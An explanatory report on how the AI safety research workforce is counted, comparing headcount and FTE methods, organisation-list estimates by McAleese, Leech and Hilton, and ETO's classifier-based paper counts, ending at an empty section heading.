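# Measuring the size, growth and migration of the AI safety research workforce

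## What a count of AI safety researchers measures

AI safety research is work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Technical work includes interpretability (the study of how a model computes its outputs), tests for dangerous abilities, and methods for making models act as their designers intend. Non-technical work covers governance, policy, strategy and advocacy. The people who do this research work for AI companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, for universities, for non-profits such as Redwood Research, for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, or independently, often on a grant. No professional register lists them, so any count has to draw on other records.

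Anyone counting AI safety researchers also has to decide who belongs to the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, report that there is no consensus on which topics the field includes. They defend a broad definition that covers any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. They also observe that people in the field often talk as if it dealt only with catastrophic risks from future systems. A 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, uses a narrow definition that includes only work to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) and excludes work on self-driving cars and bias.

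The wide definition can exclude people whom the narrow one includes. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University classifies research articles using a deliberately broad definition that includes bias, explainability and robustness to unusual inputs, but its rules make public policy papers less likely to qualify. A policy analyst who works on extinction risk would therefore count under the narrow definition but might well not count under ETO's.

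### Why people want the number

The most common reason to count AI safety researchers is to judge how neglected the problem is, because an extra person usually adds more to a problem that few people work on than to one that many do. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. It compares this with 3,000–4,000 employees at Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. The comparison is loose, since it sets people who focus on one problem against all of an organization's employees, including support staff. But the argument needs only a rough count, as it would still hold if the estimate doubled, though not if it rose a hundredfold.

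Grantmakers and the people who run training programmes need more detail than a single total for the field provides. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) assumes that a shortage of technical talent holds back safety work. It notes that MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, has supported several hundred scholars since 2021, and it tests whether IT consulting firms could supply more people. A funder choosing between consulting firms and another round of fellowships would want to know how many researchers of each kind arrive every year and how many stay.

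Some people use the count to compare safety with the rest of AI, so the number of other AI researchers matters just as much. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2022 that about 100 people worked in AI safety groups while more than 100,000 worked on AI capabilities. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites this comparison but disputes the larger figure, arguing that only researchers who advance the state of the art should count as capabilities researchers. That narrower definition could change the ratio by a large factor.

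National rivalry is another motive for counting researchers. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang describe competition between American and Chinese AI models as essentially a proxy competition for talent, which they treat as quantifiable. They study top AI researchers in general, so anyone who wants to make the same comparison for safety researchers must first define what counts as AI safety research.

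### Headcount and full-time equivalents

Government statisticians have long faced the same difficulty with research as a whole. Their standard guide is the *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It is the seventh edition of a manual that grew out of a 1963 meeting between the OECD and national experts in Frascati, Italy.

The manual defines researchers as professionals who conceive or create new knowledge, and it classifies people by what they do on a project rather than by job title, degree, seniority or type of contract. A "research scientist" who performs a technician's tasks counts as a technician, while a manager who plans the scientific side of the work counts as a researcher. Doctoral students who are paid to do research also count as researchers. Support staff are a separate category, counted only if they serve the research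 directly, so an accountant who manages one research team's budget is counted but the company's general accounting office is not. AI safety counts can be much looser. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* uses "researcher" for anyone working on AI safety.

After deciding whom to include, a statistician can measure the workforce by headcount or in full-time equivalents (FTEs). A headcount is the number of distinct people who contribute to the research. The number of FTEs is the hours that people actually spend on research in a period, usually a year, divided by the hours in a normal full-time job over the same period. Each person counts for at most one FTE in a year, however many hours they work.

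The OECD recommends collecting both headcounts and full-time equivalents (FTEs). It prefers FTEs for comparisons between countries and headcounts for describing who the researchers are. A headcount would understate research effort if it included only people whose main job is research, and overstate it if it included everyone who does any research.

An invented university lab shows how far the totals can diverge. Suppose a full-time year is 1,600 hours.

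| Member of the lab | Hours on safety research in the year | FTE | At the lab on 31 December |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Research scientist, full-time on safety all year | 1,600 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Professor, 30% of working time on safety | 480 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Engineer, 40% of working time on safety, left on 30 June | 320 | 0.2 | No |
| Doctoral student, full-time on safety, arrived on 1 July | 800 | 0.5 | Yes |
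| Analyst, two days a week, all on safety | 640 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Total | 3,840 | 2.4 | 4 people |

Five people did safety research at the lab during the year, and four were there at the end of it. The five together supplied 2.4 FTEs. All three totals are correct, though the largest is more than twice the smallest. The manual's formula gives the same FTE figure. It adds the number of full-time researchers to everyone else's research hours divided by the hours in a full-time year.

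FTE = 1 + (2,240 ÷ 1,600) = 2.4

The OECD allows statisticians to take a headcount on a given date, as an average over the year, or as the total number of people who took part in research at any time in the year. It prefers a given date, because the total for the year easily counts people twice. It also recommends leaving anyone who spends less than 0.1 full-time equivalent (FTE) on research, about 20 working days a year, out of both the headcount and the FTE total. A lawyer who advised a lab for ten days would therefore not be counted, even if the lab's website listed them.

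Adding up headcounts from several employers can count the same person more than once. If a professor spends 0.3 of a full-time year on safety research at a university and 0.2 at an AI company, both will list the professor, so the total counts jobs rather than people. Adding full-time equivalents (FTEs) reduces this problem, since the professor contributes 0.5 to the total.

National statisticians separate research from other work. Someone counting AI safety researchers must also separate safety research from other AI research, often within one person's week, and the manual does not explain how. The engineer in the example might have spent the remaining 60% of the job training larger models. A national survey would count all of that time as research, but a safety count should exclude it. When the same experiment makes a model both safer and more useful to customers, people could disagree about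 how to divide the time even with a careful timesheet.

### Stocks and flows

The number of people in the field at one date is a stock. The numbers who enter and leave over a period are flows. A simple identity connects them:

next year's stock = this year's stock + entrants − leavers

A hypothetical lab has four safety researchers on 1 January. During the year a student joins and an engineer leaves, so it still has four on 31 December. Headcounts on those two dates would show no change, even though a quarter of the original group left.

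A field that grows from 1,000 people to 1,200 may have gained 200 and lost nobody, or gained 500 and lost 300. In the second case, a funder might do better to help people stay than to train new people.

Inflows and outflows also depend on which workforce is being counted. A researcher who moves from a London non-profit to a company in San Francisco leaves the British total and enters the American one, while the worldwide total stays the same. The count also rises when an established machine-learning group starts to describe its existing work as AI safety, even though nobody has moved or done more research.

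### Four questions that people run together

"How many AI safety researchers are there?" can mean at least four things:

- How many people identify with the field?
- How many have paid jobs in it?
- How many publish in it?
- How much research time does it receive?

Whether people identify with the AI safety field often doesn't match whether they do its research. The organiser of a student AI safety group may feel fully part of the field and do no research. A statistician who studies algorithmic bias may meet Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition without ever calling the work AI safety. Paid employment is easier to check, but counting by it includes operations staff and leaves out people who work without pay. The Frascati rules do allow some unpaid people to be counted, such as retired professors who remain active in research and, under strict conditions, volunteers.

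Counting everyone who has published on AI safety includes many people with little involvement in the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) assembled 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, with 20,690 authors. Such a total counts a student who helped with one paper the same as a professor who has worked only in the field for a decade. It also leaves out company researchers whose employers keep their results internal.

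Converting a headcount into full-time equivalents (FTEs) requires data on how much time each person spends on research. The questionnaire behind *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of experts in AI safety and ethics, separates respondents who do research full-time, part-time or occasionally from those who only keep up with the literature. These categories are enough to show that a headcount would mislead, but not to calculate FTEs, because "part-time" might mean one day a week or four.

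A count of people could also stay flat while the amount of safety research rose steeply, because AI systems can now do research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates how many human researchers one company's computers could match. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher one working day, so this capacity is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a stated range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes expert-level AI systems that cost about as much to run as today's. It covers capacity for any kind of work and doesn't include an estimate of the share that would go to safety.

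### Coverage error and the kinds of evidence

Every count starts from a list, whether of organisations, papers, job profiles or grant recipients. The count has coverage error if the list omits people who belong on it or includes people who do not. These two errors can partly cancel, so a plausible total is poor evidence that the list is accurate.

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* initially contained one such error. An early version had a separate entry for people who wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, but a reader commented that four or five of the forum's top authors that year already worked at organisations elsewhere on the list. The revised entry covered only people who had written there in roughly the previous six months and whom the other entries had missed. These were about 80 people, including independent researchers,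 students and trainees. They became the largest entry in the technical table, and a list of organisations alone would have left them out, losing more than a quarter of the total of 277.

Each kind of evidence offers a different partial view:

- Lists of organisations show how many people work at places that the compiler recognises as part of the field.
- Papers show who has put their name to public research on a topic.
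- Job advertisements show which posts employers want to fill, and employee profiles, such as the LinkedIn résumés behind *How much technical talent is there?*, show how people describe their own work.
- Surveys show what people say about their work and time, provided the organisers can find them and they choose to answer.
- Company staff pages, author lists and public statements show part of the safety workforce inside AI companies.
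- Grant and fellowship records show who received money or training, which is an early sign of entry to the field.
- Career records show changes of employer, country or subject, usually some time after the move.

### Three figures that appear to conflict

80,000 Hours cites a 2025 analysis that put the field at 1,100 people, though the analysis itself counted full-time equivalents (FTEs). 80,000 Hours says this may be an undercount because the analysis covered only organisations that explicitly brand their work as AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023 and put safety at only about 2% of all AI research.

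The 1,100 did not write all 45,000 articles, which would have required nearly seven a year from each of them. The two figures cover different groups and measure different things. The 1,100 figure measures working time, at one point in time, at organisations on a list. The 45,000 figure counts articles published over six years that meet ETO's broad definition. Much of that output came from institutions that nobody would put on such a list. In ETO's newer data, for 2019–2024, Carnegie Mellon University and Tsinghua University have the most articles.

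The 2% figure is a share of AI articles, so it doesn't directly measure people or hours. It stays the same if safety research and the rest of AI grow equally fast, and it depends on which articles are counted. *Whose Safety?* (2026) put the safety share at 6.4% in 2025 among papers accepted by machine-learning and AI-ethics venues. That study covered a later year, drew on a more selective pool and used a different test of what counts as safety, so the difference between 2% and 6.4% cannot be read as growth.

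## Counts built from lists of organisations

Most published figures for the size of the AI safety field come from listing the organisations that work on AI safety, estimating how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each one devotes to it, and adding up the estimates. Stephen McAleese has done this twice, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). The second count produced the figure of 1,100 that 80,000 Hours cites.

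Earlier figures were mostly informal. McAleese's 2022 post collects several of them: about 30 researchers in 2017, about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2020, fewer than 100 in 2021, and between 100 and 200 in 2022. Benjamin Todd supplied the 2017 figure and an estimate of 100 for 2022, and later commented that his numbers were off the top of his head.

According to the same collection, about 450 of the roughly 2,000 "highly engaged" members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, worked on AI safety in 2021. That is far more than the estimate of fewer than 100 for that year, which covers only people who worked full-time on technical alignment. The 450 presumably includes people in any role.

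### The 2022 count

McAleese ranked web pages that list an organisation's researchers as his most reliable source, followed in order by answers from people who worked there, publications and posts, and LinkedIn's employee figures. For DeepMind, he counted the distinct author names on publications that the company had tagged as safety. Counting authors ignores how much each person contributed, which may help explain why his estimate for DeepMind ranges from 5 to 60.

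The technical total was 277, with a range of 99 to 558. The non-technical total was 86, with a range of 41 to 203. McAleese rounded these to 300 and 100, for a total of 400 researchers.

He gave each organisation a 95% range, then added up the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately to get the range for the total. This treats every estimate as wrong in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, many would cancel, and the usual method of taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give a range of roughly 200 to 375 for the technical total. The right width is probably somewhere in between, because one person applied one idea of safety work to every organisation, and too strict an idea would lower every estimate. Neither range allows for organisations missing from the list.

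### The 2025 count

For the second count, McAleese looked for organisations using web searches and an AI research tool, and used data from Ryan Kidd of the mentoring programme MATS. He then looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn presence and published work. When a reader asked, he said the final number for each organisation was "an intuitive guess based on this information".

He arrived at 604 FTEs in 67 active technical organisations and about 500 in 49 non-technical ones, though the published non-technical table lists 45 organisations and 489 FTEs.

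Some rows changed a good deal between the two counts, and not always upwards.

| Technical safety staff | 2022 estimate (range) | 2025 estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| UK AI Security Institute | Not yet founded | 50 |
| Anthropic | 15 (5–40) | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 (5–60) | 30 |
| OpenAI | 20 (5–50) | 15 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 25 (5–50) | 10 |
| Redwood Research | 12 (10–20) | 10 |
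| People at no listed organisation | 80 (15–150) | No such row |

One reader was surprised by the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had tried to count teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, partly by estimating their size from their research output. He accepted that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. An FTE count should include those hours, so his figures for large companies are closer to the size of the dedicated teams than to a full FTE count.

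The three companies in the table account for 85 of the 604 technical FTEs. Doubling all three estimates would raise the total by 14% to 689, which is still far below the "few thousand" that 80,000 Hours prefers.

The six largest entries on the list (the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the model-testing organisation METR, Google DeepMind, Apart Research and the interpretability company Goodfire) account for 210 FTEs, more than a third of the total. The 38 entries with five FTEs or fewer add up to only 128. If McAleese missed a dozen three-person groups, his total would be 36 FTEs too low, which is less than the number he assigned to Anthropic alone.

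Some rows are hard to interpret. McAleese assigned 20 FTEs to MATS and 18 to Constellation, which provides a shared workplace for safety researchers. If those FTEs are the people who run the programmes, they are support staff rather than researchers. If they include visiting researchers, some may also be counted under their own employers.

The 2025 list also has no row for independent researchers, although it names two individuals with one FTE each. The corresponding row in 2022 held 80 people. The totals of 277 and 604 are therefore not directly comparable, because the 2025 count mostly leaves out unaffiliated people, whom the 2022 count was meant to include.

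The boundary of what counts as AI safety is looser for non-technical work. The largest entry is the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models, with 50 FTEs. McAleese also included 15 FTEs each for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study many of AI's present effects on society. His 2022 definition, restricted to existential risk, would have excluded much of that work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have ten non-technical FTEs each, while Anthropic has no non-technical entry.

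The numbers look like guesses, since 29 of the 45 non-technical entries are multiples of five. Rounding errors of one or two people should mostly cancel over so many rows, but the error from wrongly including a whole institute will not.

### Corrections from readers

McAleese published both counts on forums that many safety researchers read. Some readers had inside knowledge of the listed organisations, and their corrections show the kinds of errors such counts tend to contain.

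In 2022 one reader argued that McAleese's non-technical total, then 93, should be about 55. McAleese cut his estimate for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge to three because its web page listed many affiliates, advisers and co-founders but only about three research staff. He cut another Cambridge institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, from ten to four because many of its fellows worked elsewhere, and removed two organisations that appeared to have no full-time researchers.

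Other readers pointed out omissions, and McAleese added eight people at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with an AI governance team, as well as technical groups in Prague and at Carnegie Mellon University. After all the revisions, the non-technical total was 86, only seven lower than the original, because large overcounts and undercounts had mostly cancelled out.

Readers found similar problems in 2025. One noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese replaced the two entries with a single row of 30, and the technical total fell from 620 to 604. The published table's bottom line still shows 645 FTEs for active and closed organisations together, although the rows add up to 629.

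A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said that it had about 18 technical FTEs rather than ten. A member of the Leverhulme Centre said that McAleese's figure of 25 FTEs was too high, because the centre covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics and perhaps a quarter of its work dealt with the governance of transformative AI. Readers had corrected much the same mistake three years earlier.

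These checks cover only organisations with a member who reads the forum and comments. One reader said that the technical list left out many Chinese groups, including some that call their work AI safety. The only Chinese entry on that list is a ten-person group at Peking University. Tsinghua University, which shares first place in the Emerging Technology Observatory's ranking by safety articles, is not listed.

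### Adding a share of academic research

Lists of organisations are a poor way to count university researchers. A computer science department may have hundreds of researchers, a few of whom study robustness or interpretability without belonging to anything called a safety group. Gavin Leech tried to include them in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020).

Leech first examined the dedicated field using several overlapping lists. On the Alignment Forum, 94 people had posted since late 2018, and he knew 37 of them to be full-time. An annual review of safety papers covered about 110 researchers. Issa Rice's database, AI Watch, gave a raw count of 778, but this included inactive people and others who worked on existential risk in general.

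He then estimated the academic contribution from the top down. He put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at between 84,000 and 103,000 and multiplied it by the share of their work that might help with long-term safety:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and CS is the part of C that overlaps with short-term safety. S is the share of AI work that aims directly at short-term safety. SL is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety (the control of very advanced systems).

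Invented values show how sensitive the formula is to SL, the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps in the long term. Suppose that 80% of AI work aims at capabilities and 5% of that overlaps with short-term safety, while another 5% of all AI work aims at short-term safety directly. If SL is a fifth, the relevant share is 1.8%, or 1,620 people out of 90,000. If SL is a fiftieth, the result is 162 people. Because SL multiplies both terms, the estimate of the academic contribution is proportional to it, and nobody has measured it.

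Leech also assumed that this adjacent work is 80% less effective per unit than dedicated work. In the invented example, the 1,620 academics would contribute as much as 324 dedicated researchers. This figure measures contribution, so it should not be added to a headcount.

Critics mostly objected to the discount. One commenter thought that dedicated safety researchers did about 70% of the valuable work, because people working on a different problem rarely help with the central questions of alignment. That would imply a much larger discount. Another commenter made the opposite objection, that Leech had missed a lot of commercial work. This commenter was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics and had to build further models to catch unusual images, a robustness problem that many companies share.

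Leech left out industry and non-technical academics because he wanted a lower bound. In a later reply he judged that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", which seems fair. The formula shows that even a tiny relevant share of academic AI research could outnumber every organisation on McAleese's 2022 list, but it cannot produce a reliable total.

### Combining the estimates

80,000 Hours originally relied on the AI Watch database alone to estimate that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500. A reader of McAleese's post checked the database that year and found that it lacked several well-known researchers and whole organisations, including the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

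At the end of 2022, Benjamin Hilton raised that estimate to 400 FTEs in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the 80,000 Hours profile of the problem. In January 2023, he explained that the increase reflected a better calculation rather than a sudden arrival of new researchers.

Hilton counted researchers, engineers and other staff who worked directly on technical safety, strategy, governance or advocacy, and included only the time they spent on existential risk. He left out people still training for such work. He also excluded engineers who built AI systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use them, and people whose work might reduce AI risk indirectly, for example by making war between great powers less likely.

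He then made three estimates under these rules. For the first, he went through the organisations in AI Watch and judged how many of the listed staff qualified. For the second, he adapted Leech's method, including the share of academic research. For the third, he used McAleese's 2022 table with small changes to the categories.

| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) |
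|---|---:|---:|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

Hilton combined them with a geometric mean (for three numbers, the cube root of their product), which gives less weight to one very high figure than an ordinary average does. The two means in the table add up to 419, close to his published 400, and about three-quarters of that is technical. Ordinary averages would have added up to 458. His 90% interval for the total was 200 to 1,000.

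Hilton separately estimated the number of people in complementary roles, such as support staff, using the ratio of all staff to researchers at organisations in AI Watch. The estimate was about 800, with an interval from 2 to 2,357. On that central estimate, the field would employ about three times as many people in total as do the work directly.

Averaging several estimates reduces error only if their errors differ, and these three have a lot in common. Leech had consulted AI Watch, he and McAleese both used Alignment Forum authors, and all three lists use the same public information about the same well-known organisations. A researcher whose employer publishes no staff list is likely to be missing from all of them. Hilton also applied his own judgement of relevance to all three estimates, so an error in it would affect every row.

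If the errors in the three estimates were fully independent, combining the published intervals would give a total of roughly 220 to 720. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the range would be about 150 to 1,080. Hilton's interval is much closer to the second range, so it includes little of the narrowing that full independence would allow. It is still somewhat too narrow if the shared errors are large.

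The estimates also measure different groups. The one based on Leech's method includes some ordinary academic computer science and comes to 680 FTEs. The other two mostly cover recognised safety organisations, and their geometric mean is about 340. Whether to use a figure near 680 or near 340 depends on whether those academics count as part of the field, and a value of 400 is a compromise between the two definitions.

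Hilton spent about two days on the count and thought more effort would not change anyone's decisions. That was reasonable for judging how neglected the field is, but a funder who wants to know whether it has grown by a third needs a more precise count.

### How far the 2025 count falls short

One reader of the 2025 analysis argued that McAleese was still missing a large part of the field. In 2022, McAleese had estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 data implied more than 100 for that year. The reader suggested that McAleese kept discovering organisations that had existed for years. If past revisions were a guide, the true number in 2025 would be 50–100% higher than his estimate, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

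McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed how he inferred past staff numbers. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily since it was founded. In 2025 he assumed that each had always been its current size, so his estimate for Google DeepMind in 2010 is 30 safety researchers.

Comparing his two tables distinguishes between these explanations. Under the 2025 rule, the organisations that his 2022 table dated to 2016 or earlier would have had 110 FTEs in 2016, close to the 108 in his 2025 table. The change of rule therefore accounts for nearly all of the revision, and the jump that prompted the reader's objection is not evidence of an undercount.

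There is better evidence for a smaller undercount in 2022. Excluding MATS, whose trainees McAleese had counted as unaffiliated, the 2025 technical table contains 18 entries that date from 2022 or earlier but appear on neither of the 2022 lists. Those 18 had 118 FTEs in 2025, or 43% of the 2022 technical total. Most were probably smaller in 2022, and McAleese may have counted some of their members as unaffiliated, so omitting them probably left fewer than 118 FTEs out of his count. This comparison cannot detect groups missing from both the 2022 and 2025 lists.

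If the 2025 list is equally incomplete, the technical total would be at most about 860, just below the bottom of the reader's range. Nearly two-thirds of the 118 FTEs are at universities, including the Stanford Center for AI Safety and research groups at Northeastern, Wisconsin and Peking University, which fits Leech's argument about where an organisation list is weakest.

The researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI raised the same objection about branding that 80,000 Hours had raised. McAleese agreed, and said he was using the headcount of AI safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. In a 2024 discussion, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he had already suspected that academic safety research was growing faster than the new organisations, and that the true total could be much higher than his model's estimate.

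80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* also uses the higher figure of a few thousand, though not all of these people focus on the danger of AI systems seeking power. 80,000 Hours still cited the 2025 analysis, and no newer count, in February 2026.

80,000 Hours gives no calculation for its figure of a few thousand people. Raising McAleese's total by 50–100% would give 1,650 to 2,200 FTEs, only the low end of "a few thousand". The remaining gap could reflect part-time contributors, since 80,000 Hours refers to people and McAleese to FTEs, or a broader definition of the relevant risks.

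## Counts of papers and the line around the field

Lists of organisations miss most university researchers, but a count of papers can include them through their publications, without anyone needing to know their departments. Deciding which papers belong is the hard part because, as ETO points out, AI safety has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the main research repositories.

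In 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown research centre that runs ETO, compared ways of finding AI papers and concluded that the method of selection can change the result. The effect is probably larger for AI safety, which has a vaguer boundary than AI as a whole.

### How people choose the papers

The simplest method is a keyword search. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large research databases for papers that contained an AI term, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. This gave them 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They read these and kept 383, or 14%. The rest were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use.

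In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), Toner and Acharya used citations to find relevant papers that lack the expected words. They started from CSET's map of science, which groups papers into clusters by their citation links. They looked for work on robustness (whether a system copes with attacks and unfamiliar conditions), interpretability, and reward learning (ways for a system to infer what people want from it).

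They first found 42 clusters in which at least half of the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained a keyword. After reading some titles from each cluster, they cut the list to 13. One of the rejected topics was spelling correction, which had presumably been picked up because "error correction" was a keyword. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from the remaining clusters and dropped any in which fewer than 40% of the papers looked relevant. That left eight clusters with 15,197 papers, less than 1% of the 1.9 million papers in all AI clusters.

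The total includes irrelevant papers because it counts every paper in each cluster. Toner and Acharya's own estimates of relevance imply that about 12,700 of the 15,197 belong in the count. Their appendix gives lower estimates for two clusters (56% instead of 81% in one case), which would reduce the figure to about 12,400.

The method also left out some of the field's best-known work. Toner and Acharya noticed another cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI, 41% of which seemed relevant. It included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned general worries about advanced AI into technical problems. They described this cluster separately and did not count it in the total because it was not mainly technical work in their three areas.

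More recent counts use language models, which can apply a written definition to every title and abstract. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers that matched a term but were about something else. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both, a group that includes any safety paper with even one ethics term.

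### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well any of these methods works:

precision = selected papers that belong ÷ all selected papers

recall = selected papers that belong ÷ all papers that belong

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 AI papers are about safety. A classifier finds 80% of the safety papers and wrongly selects 1% of the others. It selects 1,600 safety papers and 980 of the 98,000 other papers, for a total of 2,580. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 62%. The total is 29% too high, even though the classifier missed a fifth of the safety papers.

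A 1% error rate distorts the count this much because there are 49 other papers for every safety paper. If 10,000 of the 100,000 papers were about safety, the same classifier would select 8,000 of them and 900 others. Its total of 8,900 would be 11% too low.

This also distorts measurements of growth. If the number of safety papers rose from 2,000 to 10,000 while the total stayed at 100,000, the field would have grown fivefold, but the classifier's count would have grown only about 3.4-fold.

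### ETO's definition and classifier

ETO counts research as AI safety if it focuses on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world conditions, with few harmful side effects. The definition covers robustness, explainability, bias, alignment with human values, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It also covers less obvious topics, such as user training and AI systems that coordinate with people.

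ETO counts a paper only if its connection to deployed systems is direct. A paper on how to make a system follow a particular idea of fairness would probably count, while a philosophical argument about what fairness means would not. ETO also leaves out most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, studies of AI safety research itself, and research agendas. The exclusion of research agendas would probably rule out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which is also missing from Toner and Acharya's total. ETO's rule is to leave out any article whose relevance is unclear.

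Nobody could apply these rules by hand to every AI article, so ETO trained a classifier, which it describes in the *Documentation* of its article database. Staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand, some from AI research in general and others from conferences, workshops and repositories where safety work was likely to appear. They added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and used weak supervision, in which analysts write many rough labelling rules and software combines the results into provisional labels.

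Most of the 83 rules matched words, patterns or publication dates, while 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only rules with at least 74% precision on a set of test articles. It then trained the final classifier on the provisional labels. On hand-labelled articles that ETO had set aside, the classifier had 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall.

Safety articles were far more common in the test than in AI research as a whole, so those scores may not hold for the whole field. If they did, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel and ETO's total would be about 9% too high. ETO also published an average score across safety and non-safety articles, which implies that about 31% of the test articles were about safety and that the classifier wrongly selected about 13% of the rest. That second rate must be lower across all AI research, because the classifier selects only about 2%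 of all AI articles. The non-safety articles in the test were probably harder to classify than average, since many came from places that publish safety work.

The classifier's precision on AI research as a whole is therefore unknown, and the estimated number of safety articles depends heavily on it. ETO's 45,000 safety articles for 2018–2023 are 2% of all AI articles, which implies about 2.25 million AI articles. If recall is 80%, the true number of safety articles is about 53,500 if the classifier wrongly selects 0.1% of other AI articles, and about 28,500 if it wrongly selects 1%.

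People also interpret the definition differently. When other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first label 75% of the time. Two people who each marked 31% of articles as safety at random would agree 57% of the time, so 75% is only moderate agreement. ETO calls its results estimates for this reason.

The broad definition affects which companies rank near the top. In ETO's data for 2019–2024, the engineering company Robert Bosch ranks eighth among companies with 93 safety articles, ahead of Nvidia with 83. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten. Bosch's rank makes sense if safety includes the reliability of AI in cars and machinery, but it would surprise anyone using the list to find who works on controlling very advanced AI.

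ETO's data also covers only public articles with an English title or abstract. It includes few articles from Chinese journals, and its data for the most recent two years may be significantly incomplete.

### Why the American share fell

ETO has published three sets of figures for AI safety research, the first in April 2024, the second a year later and the third in 2026. Each set covers six years, and consecutive sets share five of those years.

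| Period | Safety articles | US share | US articles | China share | US share of top-cited articles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | About 12,000 | 12% | 58% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | About 13,500 | 12% | 44% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 30% |

The US article counts in the first two rows and the total in the third are calculated from the published shares. An article counts for each country where at least one author gives an address.

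America's published share of AI safety research has almost halved, but the first drop, from 40% to 30%, is too sudden to reflect a real decline. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave the 40% figure, and the next release differed mainly in replacing 2017 with 2023. If American authors had written about 40% of the 2017 articles, they would have had to appear on fewer than a fifth of the 2023 articles to bring the average down to 30%. The other published shares did not rise to match, as China stayed at 12% and Europe went from 19% to 18%.

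Missing author addresses are one possible explanation. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its research almanac, an article without them still counts toward the overall total but may not count toward any country's. So if more articles lack addresses, every country's share falls, though a real increase in a country's output can hide the effect.

There is much better evidence for the second drop. The number of American articles fell by about 1,700 when ETO replaced 2018 with 2024, although the same release shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Replacing a low-output year with a high-output one should have raised the count, so ETO must have removed American articles from the earlier years or stopped assigning them to the United States.

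ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, from October 2025, describes a change that could have caused this. ETO rebuilt its data on authors' institutions and countries, and warned that the corrections had lowered some publication counts. It also stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7% of its publications as a result. ETO found that the loss was fairly even across regions, so it should have had little effect on national shares. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 figures use the rebuilt data.

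If output grew steadily within each period, extending the old data to 2024 would give about 14,600 American articles out of 56,000, or 26%. About four points of the drop from 30% to 21% would then reflect faster growth elsewhere, and about five would come from the revised data. All the inputs are rounded, so this split could easily be off by a point or two.

The United States probably lost some ground, since Chinese output grew much faster in the rebuilt data. But the fall from 40% to 21% is a poor measure of that loss, and it provides no evidence that safety researchers left the country. A reliable trend would require recalculating every year with the same data and the same rules.

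### What the leading conferences accept

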